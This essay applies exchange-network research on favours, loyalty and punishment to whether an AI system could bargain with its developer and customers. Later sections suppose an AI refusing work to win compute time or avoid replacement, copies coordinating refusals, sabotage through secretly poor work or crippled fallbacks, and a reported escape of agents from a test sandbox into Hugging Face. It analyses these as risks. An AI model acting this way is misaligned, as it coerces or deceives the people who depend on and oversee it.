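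A likely reason is that favours don't produce the bidding that negotiations do. In negotiations, A can compare offers from B and C and take the better one. If the rules allow one deal per round, A loses nothing by turning the other down. With favours, A can receive something from both B and C but has no offers to compare. A uses power by returning favours less often.

Suppose B and C each do A one favour per round, and A does one favour per round, alternating between them. After ten rounds, A has received 20 favours and done 10, while B and C have each done 10 and received 5. The arrangement benefits A, but if A neglected B for too long, B might stop, and C's favours would not make up for the loss. A therefore has a reason to keep both partners reasonably satisfied.

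Outside options still affect power when people exchange favours. In *The value of exchange*, Molm found that a person's power over a partner increased with the value of that person's exchanges with others. This held for both negotiated and reciprocal exchange, and the effect was about as strong as that of having alternative partners available.

Favours also affect how people feel about each other. Molm, Takahashi and Peterson (2000), in *Risk and trust in social exchange*, found more trust and stronger emotional attachment in reciprocal exchange than in negotiated exchange. Someone who returns a favour could have kept the benefit and done nothing, so returning it is much stronger evidence of good faith than keeping to a binding agreement. Neuhofer and colleagues describe a later experiment in which people held a partner more responsible for the outcome of a negotiation than for the same outcome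 in reciprocal exchange, and tended to see negotiating partners as tougher and less helpful.

Edward Lawler and his colleagues, by contrast, found stronger positive emotions in negotiated exchange, and argued that reaching an agreement is a joint task that can bring people together. Ko Kuwabara tested both views in 2011. Cohesion was highest in cooperative negotiations, lower when people did each other favours, and lowest in competitive negotiations. The experiments in which a central person lost mostly used competitive negotiations, so they probably understate how much attachment can develop between people who negotiate regularly.

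Negotiated exchange and favours can also occur in the same relationship, as when business partners help each other out between contracts. In a 2013 experiment that Neuhofer and colleagues review, negotiated exchange was less unequal when the partners also did each other favours.

### Loyalty to a familiar partner

Lawler and Jeongkoo Yoon theorized that repeated deals build loyalty because each successful deal makes people feel a little better about the relationship and makes the partner more predictable. In their 1996 test, people who saw their relationship as more cohesive were more likely to stay with a partner despite a better alternative, to give the partner small unconditional gifts, and to contribute to a joint project whose profits the two would share equally.

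Loyalty benefits whichever side would otherwise have to match a rival's offer. In the high-pay groups of the 1983 experiment, E took about 17 of the 24 points from either partner. Suppose an E values a deal with D, the familiar but weak person in the middle, 3 points more than a deal with F. D can then keep that E by offering 14 points instead of 17, which leaves D with 10 instead of 7. This hurts F, who now has to offer more than 17 to get a deal.

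Loyalty can also protect the strong person. Suppose F has been getting 7 points from E, and a newcomer offers an even split of 12 points each. Without loyalty, E would have to raise F's share to 12. If F values familiarity with E at 3 points, E only has to offer 9 and can keep 15.

Lawler and Yoon's results suggest that people in strong positions can't count on much loyalty from partners they exploit. In 1998 they found that partners with equal power made deals more often, felt more positive about the relationship and were more likely to stay together when the researchers later gave them a better alternative. In another experiment, described by Neuhofer and colleagues, Lawler and colleagues (2006) found that people who preferred to deal with each other felt more committed than people who would have preferred someone else but had no choice. Partners who can deal only with a hub resemble the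 second group, so they may well leave when another link becomes available.

In 2011, Shane Thye, Lawler and Yoon studied whether people in competitive exchange networks came to see themselves as a group. When a network's structure encouraged more frequent exchange, people in strong positions were more willing to share resources against their own interest, but people in weak positions were not. This may be because people find it easier to be generous when they are sure of getting another deal.

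However, when Molm and colleagues let people choose between two relationships in 2007, participants chose mainly for the material benefits they expected and less for the value of the relationship itself. Unlike the material benefits, which were obvious from the start, that value became clear only after repeated exchange. Loyalty may keep somebody from leaving for an extra point or two, but they would probably leave for a much better offer.

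### The power to punish

A person whom others can easily replace gains little by withholding a deal, but the ability to do harm doesn't depend on being hard to replace. Suppose D, the person in the middle of the 1983 network, could take 5 points from an E who dealt with F instead. E's 17 points from F would then be worth only 12, so E should be willing to accept 12 from D. But if F could punish E in the same way, E would lose 5 points whichever partner it chose, and D would be no better off than before.

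Molm spent ten years studying this kind of power in experiments. Participants could both reward and punish each other, for instance by punishing a partner who failed to reward them. In *Dependence and risk* (1997), a chapter of her book on the project, Molm reports very low rates of punishment among all participants, even those with a strong incentive to use it. Punishment also declined over time, before it could change the partner's behaviour.

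The power to punish had correspondingly weak effects. Molm (1997), in *The effects of coercion*, reports that people at a disadvantage in exchanging rewards seldom punished their partners to get more, although they could. She attributes this to fear of loss, dependence on the partner and norms of fairness. Although weak people have the most to gain from a credible threat, they also risk losing the most if a partner retaliates or stops rewarding them.

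This is partly because people can use reward power without intending to. If someone deals with C because C offers more, B gets nothing and may then raise the next offer, although nobody may have meant to put pressure on B. To use punishment, however, a person has to decide to harm a partner and time the punishment so that the partner connects it with a failure to reward.

*The structural determination of power use* (Molm, 1997) tested this explanation by creating conditions in which an advantage in reward power or punishment power led people to use it. Under those conditions, the two kinds of power had equal effects on who got what. Punishment also worked better when it carried no risk of retaliation and people used it more.

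These findings are evidence against the view, common among earlier theorists, that coercion becomes less effective the more people use it. They suggest that punishment had weak effects mainly because people rarely used it. They are less informative about relationships in which both sides can retaliate, because removing the risk of retaliation changes the partner's options as well as how often people punish.

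Molm's theory in *A theory of coercion in social exchange* applies only where people exchange without negotiating and can neither change the links nor avoid a partner's punishments. If people can leave, threats become riskier. An E who can get 17 points from F has good reason to break off contact with a D who imposes fines, but an F with only one good partner may have to accept the fines. The power to punish could then favour the side that already has better alternatives.

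## Whether an AI system that many depend on could bargain from its position

In a diagram of who uses which software, a popular AI system is the hub of a large star, linked to thousands of companies, few of which are linked to each other. The experiments give little reason to think that this position alone would let the system set its terms. Serving one customer usually doesn't stop it from serving another, so its deals are mostly independent, and theory predicts that a hub with independent links will split the gains evenly with each partner, however many it has.

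The drawing also hides who would do the bargaining, since a customer who pays for an AI system makes the deal with a company.

### The system, its developer and its host

The system is a trained model and the software that runs it. Its developer trains the model, sets the prices and decides who may use it. The host owns the computers it runs on. One company can be both developer and host, but many models have several hosts. For example, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud also sell access to Anthropic's Claude models and set their own schedules for retiring them, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026).

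If customers can't do without an AI system, its developer has market power and can raise the price and keep the money. Similarly, the owner of a city's only bridge can charge a high toll, but the bridge itself has no bargaining power. An AI system could have bargaining power only if it wanted something that people could give it, such as more computing time or a promise not to replace it, and could refuse to work until it got it. This section assumes a system with such aims and leaves open whether any present system has them.

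Even then, the system reaches its customers only through its developer and its host, which puts them in the place of critical middlemen. Suppose that a service earns 24 points, that nobody can replace the system, the developer or the host, and that they therefore share equally, as in the coat example. Each gets 8 points. If the developer can put another model in the system's place, the system gets nothing and the two companies get 12 each. (The points in this section are illustrative.)

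Developers replace their models routinely. OpenAI gave six months' notice that it would shut down GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 on 11 December 2026 (TecAdmin, *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026*, 2026). Programs that still request one of these models after that date get an error. Google chose to redirect requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to a newer model from 1 December, so its customers' programs keep working with a different model. In both cases the developer set the date. Wide use did not stop the developer, on which the models depended, from withdrawing them.

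### What a customer stands to lose

Suppose a company gains 24 points from an AI system, before paying for it, and could get 20 from a rival after paying the rival's price. The company will leave if its supplier takes more than 4 points, so the two are really bargaining over those 4. ("Supplier" here means the system, developer and host together.)

How the supplier and each customer divide the 4 points depends partly on the supplier's capacity. If it has room for everybody, equal dependence gives each side half. If it has to turn customers away, those left out will offer more for a place until they would do just as well with the rival.

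| Points the supplier gets per customer | Room for everybody | Some customers turned away |
|---|---|---|
| Rival worth 20 points | 2 | Up to 4 |
| No rival | 12 | Up to 24 |

A rival with spare capacity limits the bidding, as the 8-point link did in the 1983 network. If the rival is also full, that limit disappears, so a general shortage of computing capacity would help suppliers more than any one supplier's popularity would.

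*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) described growing competition for customers in August 2026. Suppliers were resetting customers' usage limits, which they probably would not have done without spare capacity. In December, however, access to Astra, OpenAI's most advanced model, was still restricted, though OpenAI was extending it to more businesses. Safety concerns may explain that restriction better than a lack of computers.

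### How close the alternatives are

The most secure fallback is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Its developer can stop improving it but can't take back the copies. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many tests of AI models into a single index, found that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on the index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives the lag in October 2025 as about three months, so there's no sign that it is closing.

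A customer who lost every closed model could thus still get roughly the capabilities those models had four months earlier. Someone who uses AI to sort invoices would hardly notice the difference. The loss matters much more if an opponent still has the newer system, as in computer security. The British AI Security Institute (AISI) treats the lag in that field as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before similar capabilities become available without the same safeguards. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that AISI put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten. In October 2026 Epoch AI found a lag of six to seven months.

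These figures may be too favourable to the open models. *How far behind are open models* compared results on public tests with results on private ones, which are harder for developers to prepare for, and concluded that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that held for Epoch's index, the lag would be closer to eight months than four. But the paper also notes that private testers may have run open models through outside hosts whose versions performed worse, which would exaggerate the gap.

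Other closed models are closer substitutes. In Epoch's data, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which came out between February and April 2026, scored between 156.1 and 156.7. The uncertainty in each score is several times larger than the differences between them. A customer of any one of these developers could have switched to either of the other two, at least for the abilities the index measures.

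Leads among AI models have also been short. GPT-4 held first place for about a year after March 2023, and the next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI. After Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, the lead changed hands 17 times and the median lead lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. These two figures cover the period up to about the end of June 2026, since Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced the finding on 8 July.

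The median stay is measured for models, not companies. A developer whose new model overtakes its old one stays ahead, so it may keep its market power for much longer than seven weeks. Counting models is appropriate for a system that wanted to bargain on its own behalf, because a successor from the same developer can replace it as completely as a rival's model can, and probably with less trouble for customers.

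GPT-4's year as the leading model is the best evidence that an AI system could bargain from its position. A customer who needed the best model in 2023 had no alternative for months. One long lead doesn't make another likely, but the seven-week figure is a median, so the next lead could last much longer.

### What it costs to change supplier

A good alternative protects a customer only if the customer can move to it. The shutdown of GPT-5 gives some idea of how hard moving is, although the replacements came from the same developer. TecAdmin found that most programs needed only a new model name. But some settings had changed, and versions that customers had trained further on their own data stopped working on the same day as the original.

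The prices depended on which replacement a customer chose. Suppose a company sends GPT-5 mini a billion tokens a month (tokens are the short pieces of text by which developers charge) and gets 200 million back. At the prices TecAdmin lists for 1 December 2026, its monthly bill would change as follows:

| Model | Price per million tokens, in / out | Monthly bill |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | $0.25 / $2.00 | $650 |
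| GPT-6.1 Terra, the recommended replacement | $1.00 / $5.00 | $2,000 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $200 |

A customer who switches to the recommended replacement pays three times as much, while one whose work is simple enough for Luna saves more than two-thirds. OpenAI could therefore charge customers more if they need the better replacement, unless they found another supplier. This bargaining power again belongs to OpenAI, and GPT-5 mini gained nothing from being hard to replace cheaply.

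The time it takes to replace an AI system can matter more to its bargaining power than the price of replacing it. Suppose a hospital loses 10 points for every day without its AI system. If the staff have a tested replacement that can take over in two days, a threat to stop work puts 20 points at risk. If they need sixty days to rebuild and check everything, the threat puts 600 points at risk. Deep integration can thus give a system bargaining power even if its replacement would be just as good.

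The power to stop work is hard to use repeatedly. A supplier that stops work once gives all its customers a reason to prepare a fallback, so its next threat puts fewer days of work at risk. Customers who have never had an interruption may be the most exposed, because they have had no reason to test their fallback.

A customer with several suppliers can still be exposed, just as a participant with several partners could be in the laboratory. A company that buys Claude from Anthropic, Amazon and Google is protected if one host fails, but not if Anthropic withdraws the model from all three.

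### OpenAI's attempt to leave Cursor

In August 2026 OpenAI tried to withdraw its models from Cursor, a programming tool that lets users choose among models from several developers. SpaceX, Elon Musk's company, had just bought Cursor for $60 billion. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), published on 28 August, proposed ending access on 12 November and ruled out supplying any new models before then. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms of service, because Musk's companies had broken agreements with it before. Its contract with Cursor allowed it to cancel for a limited time after a change of ownership, and 76 days was the longest notice it could give.

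Cursor did not seem to depend much on OpenAI. Its co-founder Michael Truell put OpenAI's share of user traffic at about 5 per cent, as quoted in The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026). Within hours of the announcement, Anthropic promised more computing capacity for Claude in Cursor, according to Business Today's *OpenAI vs Elon Musk* (2026), and Musk said he couldn't care less. One would expect Anthropic's promise from a competitor that gains when another supplier leaves.

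Truell's figure should be read with some caution, because he had an interest in making the threat look small and a share of traffic doesn't measure how valuable the work was. Programmers may have kept OpenAI's models for their hardest problems. The figure also describes models that Cursor already had, whereas OpenAI was refusing to supply the next ones, including Astra. And Cursor had attracted users by offering a choice of models, so a company built around one supplier would have had much more to lose.

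Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) described two ways individual programmers could keep using OpenAI's models instead of switching to another. They could pay OpenAI directly and connect their own account to Cursor, although this would not work for features such as autocomplete and background agents. Or they could install OpenAI's own programming assistant, Codex, inside Cursor. Because OpenAI could reach programmers without relying on Cursor as a middleman, it had less to lose by leaving. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argued that the withdrawal would strengthen Codex and turn access to models into a weapon against competitors.

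The access never ended, as OpenAI extended it on 12 November without setting a new end date, and the two companies announced a new agreement on 2 December. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that Cursor, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, kept OpenAI's models and gained Astra, and that the agreement included stronger protections on how SpaceX could use the models and their output. The companies did not disclose the financial terms, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026).

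It's hard to tell who gave way. OpenAI had asked for assurance about the use of its models and got stronger protections, so the threat may have worked. But it also dropped a cancellation it had called necessary and supplied the model it had wanted to withhold. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* repeats two guesses by the news site TechCrunch: OpenAI did not want to lose a popular outlet while trying to raise its revenue before a stock market listing, and SpaceX preferred to keep OpenAI in a product that had cost it $60 billion. Both would have lost something if talks had failed, which fits a settlement, but it's impossible to tell who had more bargaining power without knowing the terms.

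TechCrunch also suggested that SpaceX hoped to win OpenAI as a customer for its data centres, and said Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for such capacity. If that is right, SpaceX hosts Anthropic, sells Anthropic's models through Grok Build and competes with Anthropic through its own models. Anthropic would have more to lose than OpenAI by withdrawing from a SpaceX product, because it also needs SpaceX's computers. In such a case, the host could hold much of the bargaining power.

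People at the companies made all these decisions, and the models served Cursor's users throughout. The dispute is therefore evidence about developers, hosts and customers, but not direct evidence about a system that refuses to work for its own reasons.

### Whether a system could withhold its own work

A refusal gives an AI system bargaining power only if it harms somebody more than meeting the system's demand would, and if that person expects the refusal to last. Both conditions are hard to satisfy. If a system stops answering, engineers will probably treat this as a fault. They can restart it, restore an earlier version or send the requests to another model, and if one of these works, they have no reason to negotiate.

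The developer can also train the system until it no longer refuses. An employer can't do this to striking workers, and participants in the exchange-network experiments couldn't change their partners' aims. Retraining is an extreme form of one of Emerson's remedies, in which the weaker side gets the stronger side to value it more. If retraining is quick and reliable, the system has almost no bargaining power, however many customers depend on it.

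The system's fallback is poor too. Without its developer and host it has no computers to run on, so if negotiation failed it could lose everything it was bargaining for, while the developer would lose only this model's advantage over the next best one.

A refusal could still work in some circumstances. The developer might be unable to tell whether retraining had changed the system's aims or only taught it to hide them. Restoring an earlier version might mean giving up abilities that customers rely on. Competition between developers protects customers, but it also makes delay more harmful to each developer. If a model typically leads for about seven weeks, a two-week stoppage uses up more than a quarter of that time. A developer in this position might prefer to grant a small request, such as keeping an old version available, and carry on.

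The same rivalry can therefore weaken a system's bargaining position with its customers and strengthen its position with its developer. How much stronger its position with the developer becomes depends on what the system asks for. A developer that would give up a little computing time to avoid a stoppage might well accept a two-week stoppage rather than give up control over future training.

### Copies that act together

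A popular AI system runs as many copies at once. If the copies acted as separate participants with their own interests, they would compete. A customer refused by one copy could turn to another, so no copy could demand much.

Copies of one AI model have the same training and may reach the same decision without exchanging messages, so a customer refused by one copy could be refused by the others too. The usual weakness of a coalition is that its members can gain by undercutting each other. Copies might avoid this, because they would gain nothing by it if they all aimed for the same outcome.

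The copies' similarity also helps the developer. Once the developer finds a change that makes one copy work again, it can apply that change to all of them.

A coalition of copies would also leave out rivals' models, open-weight models, older versions and the people who used to do the work, any of which might replace it. Its position would change if models from several developers refused together, or if customers had dismissed everyone who knew how to do the work.

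Customers can also act together. Suppose that 100 companies would each lose 20 points in a stoppage, and that a shared fallback costs 300 points to build and prevents the loss. No company would pay for it alone, but if they split the cost equally, each would pay 3 points to avoid losing 20. Each company would still prefer the others to pay. A fallback that customers can use without their main supplier's consent would also limit what the developer could charge, so customers have reason to build one even if they never expect an AI system to bargain.

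### Experiments with language-model agents

Companies already let AI systems bargain for them. Walmart, for example, uses agents from the firm Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers. To test how well such agents do, Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between language-model agents, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller negotiated over a quantity and a payment, and only the buyer knew how strong demand for the product was. The prompts explained the pay-offs but gave no advice on what to offer.

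The agents reached agreement in 98.9 per cent of negotiations. They took about three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the game-theoretic solution. Later agreements were worth less, so the agents lost between 21 and 34 per cent of the possible gains through delay. The weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, while the strongest never did.

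The division of the gains differed greatly between developers. When models negotiated with copies of themselves, the buyer got this share on average:

| Developer | Buyer's share |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 40% |
| Google | 50% |
| Alibaba | 70% |

More capable models didn't reliably do better. Among OpenAI's models, replacing a GPT-5.2 buyer with the weaker GPT-5 mini lowered the buyer's share from 37.9 to 35.2 per cent. But Alibaba's strongest model kept only 27 per cent when it sold to other developers' models, the worst result of any leading model in that role.

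The instructions mattered more than either. Each agent's prompt stated how much value an agreement lost with each round of delay, and both sides knew these figures. The figures accounted for 90 per cent of the variation that the design could explain in how the gains were divided. A company can thus make its agent a tougher negotiator by telling it to be patient, however much the company would really lose by waiting.

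These results support the distinction between a system and whoever deploys it. The agents bargained on behalf of a buyer or a seller, on terms the researchers had set, and had nothing to gain for themselves. Each agent also had only one possible partner, so none risked exclusion and network position could not matter.

No published study seems to have repeated the exchange-network experiments with language-model agents, and the nearest work leaves the main question open. *Investigating and Extending Homans' Social Exchange Theory* (2025) reports that, in a simplified setting, language-model agents behaved as the sociologist George Homans's theory of exchange predicts. But agents trained on texts about such theories might reproduce the predictions without responding to incentives as people do. *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among Large Language Model agents* (2024) examined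 whether agents can infer a network's structure from dealings with their neighbours and adapt to it. Fixed links did not keep these agents cooperating, but the study tested models from 2024, and cooperating in a social dilemma is a different task from dividing 24 points.

In a test where 100 language-model agents chose their own collaborators, agents that were already prominent attracted more links, and in some cases the weaker models ended up in the centre. Being central in this test meant exchanging more messages, so the result is only weak evidence about who would get better terms.

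Repeating the 1983 experiment would be fairly simple. Five agents could bargain for 27 rounds, knowing only their own links. The researchers would have to move the models between positions, because a fixed assignment could easily confuse the effect of a model with that of its position. The average buyer's share differed by 30 percentage points between OpenAI's and Alibaba's models, while the Es in the high-pay groups of 1983 gained only about 22 percentage points over an even split. The researchers should also disguise the network, because the models may have read about the original result. If the agents in the Es' positions still moved towards 20 of the 24 points, this would show that they respond to exclusion much as the simulated actors did, but not that they would use such an advantage for themselves.

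### Getting something without a deal

Exchange theory describes what people can obtain when they need others to agree. It assumes that a participant whose offers nobody accepts gets nothing. An AI system that could take what it wanted, or get it by deceiving people, would not face that limit.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) mentions the incident as the reason OpenAI slowed Astra's development. Because the agents didn't need Hugging Face's agreement, it made no difference how many customers depended on the agents or how easily those customers could have switched.

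Deception can also work from a weak position. A system that secretly does poor work, or secretly favours the other side when it negotiates for a customer, makes no demand that anyone could refuse. Its customers may not look for a replacement because they don't know anything is wrong. A system that helps maintain its customers' fallback could make the fallback useless, and they would find out only when they needed it.

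Weak bargaining power is therefore not evidence that a system is safe. It might make a system with its own aims less safe, since a system that can't get something by trading has more reason to try other means. Giving the system more bargaining power isn't an obvious remedy. The system might then keep its agreements because it would have more to lose by breaking them, but it would also be harder to refuse its demands or switch it off.

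Open-weight models are the best protection against dependence, because nobody can withdraw them, and this limits what any system or developer can demand. But it also means that nobody can recall a model that turns out to be dangerous. Users can also easily bypass its safeguards. AISI regards the release of open-weight models with dangerous capabilities as a lasting and irreversible risk of misuse.
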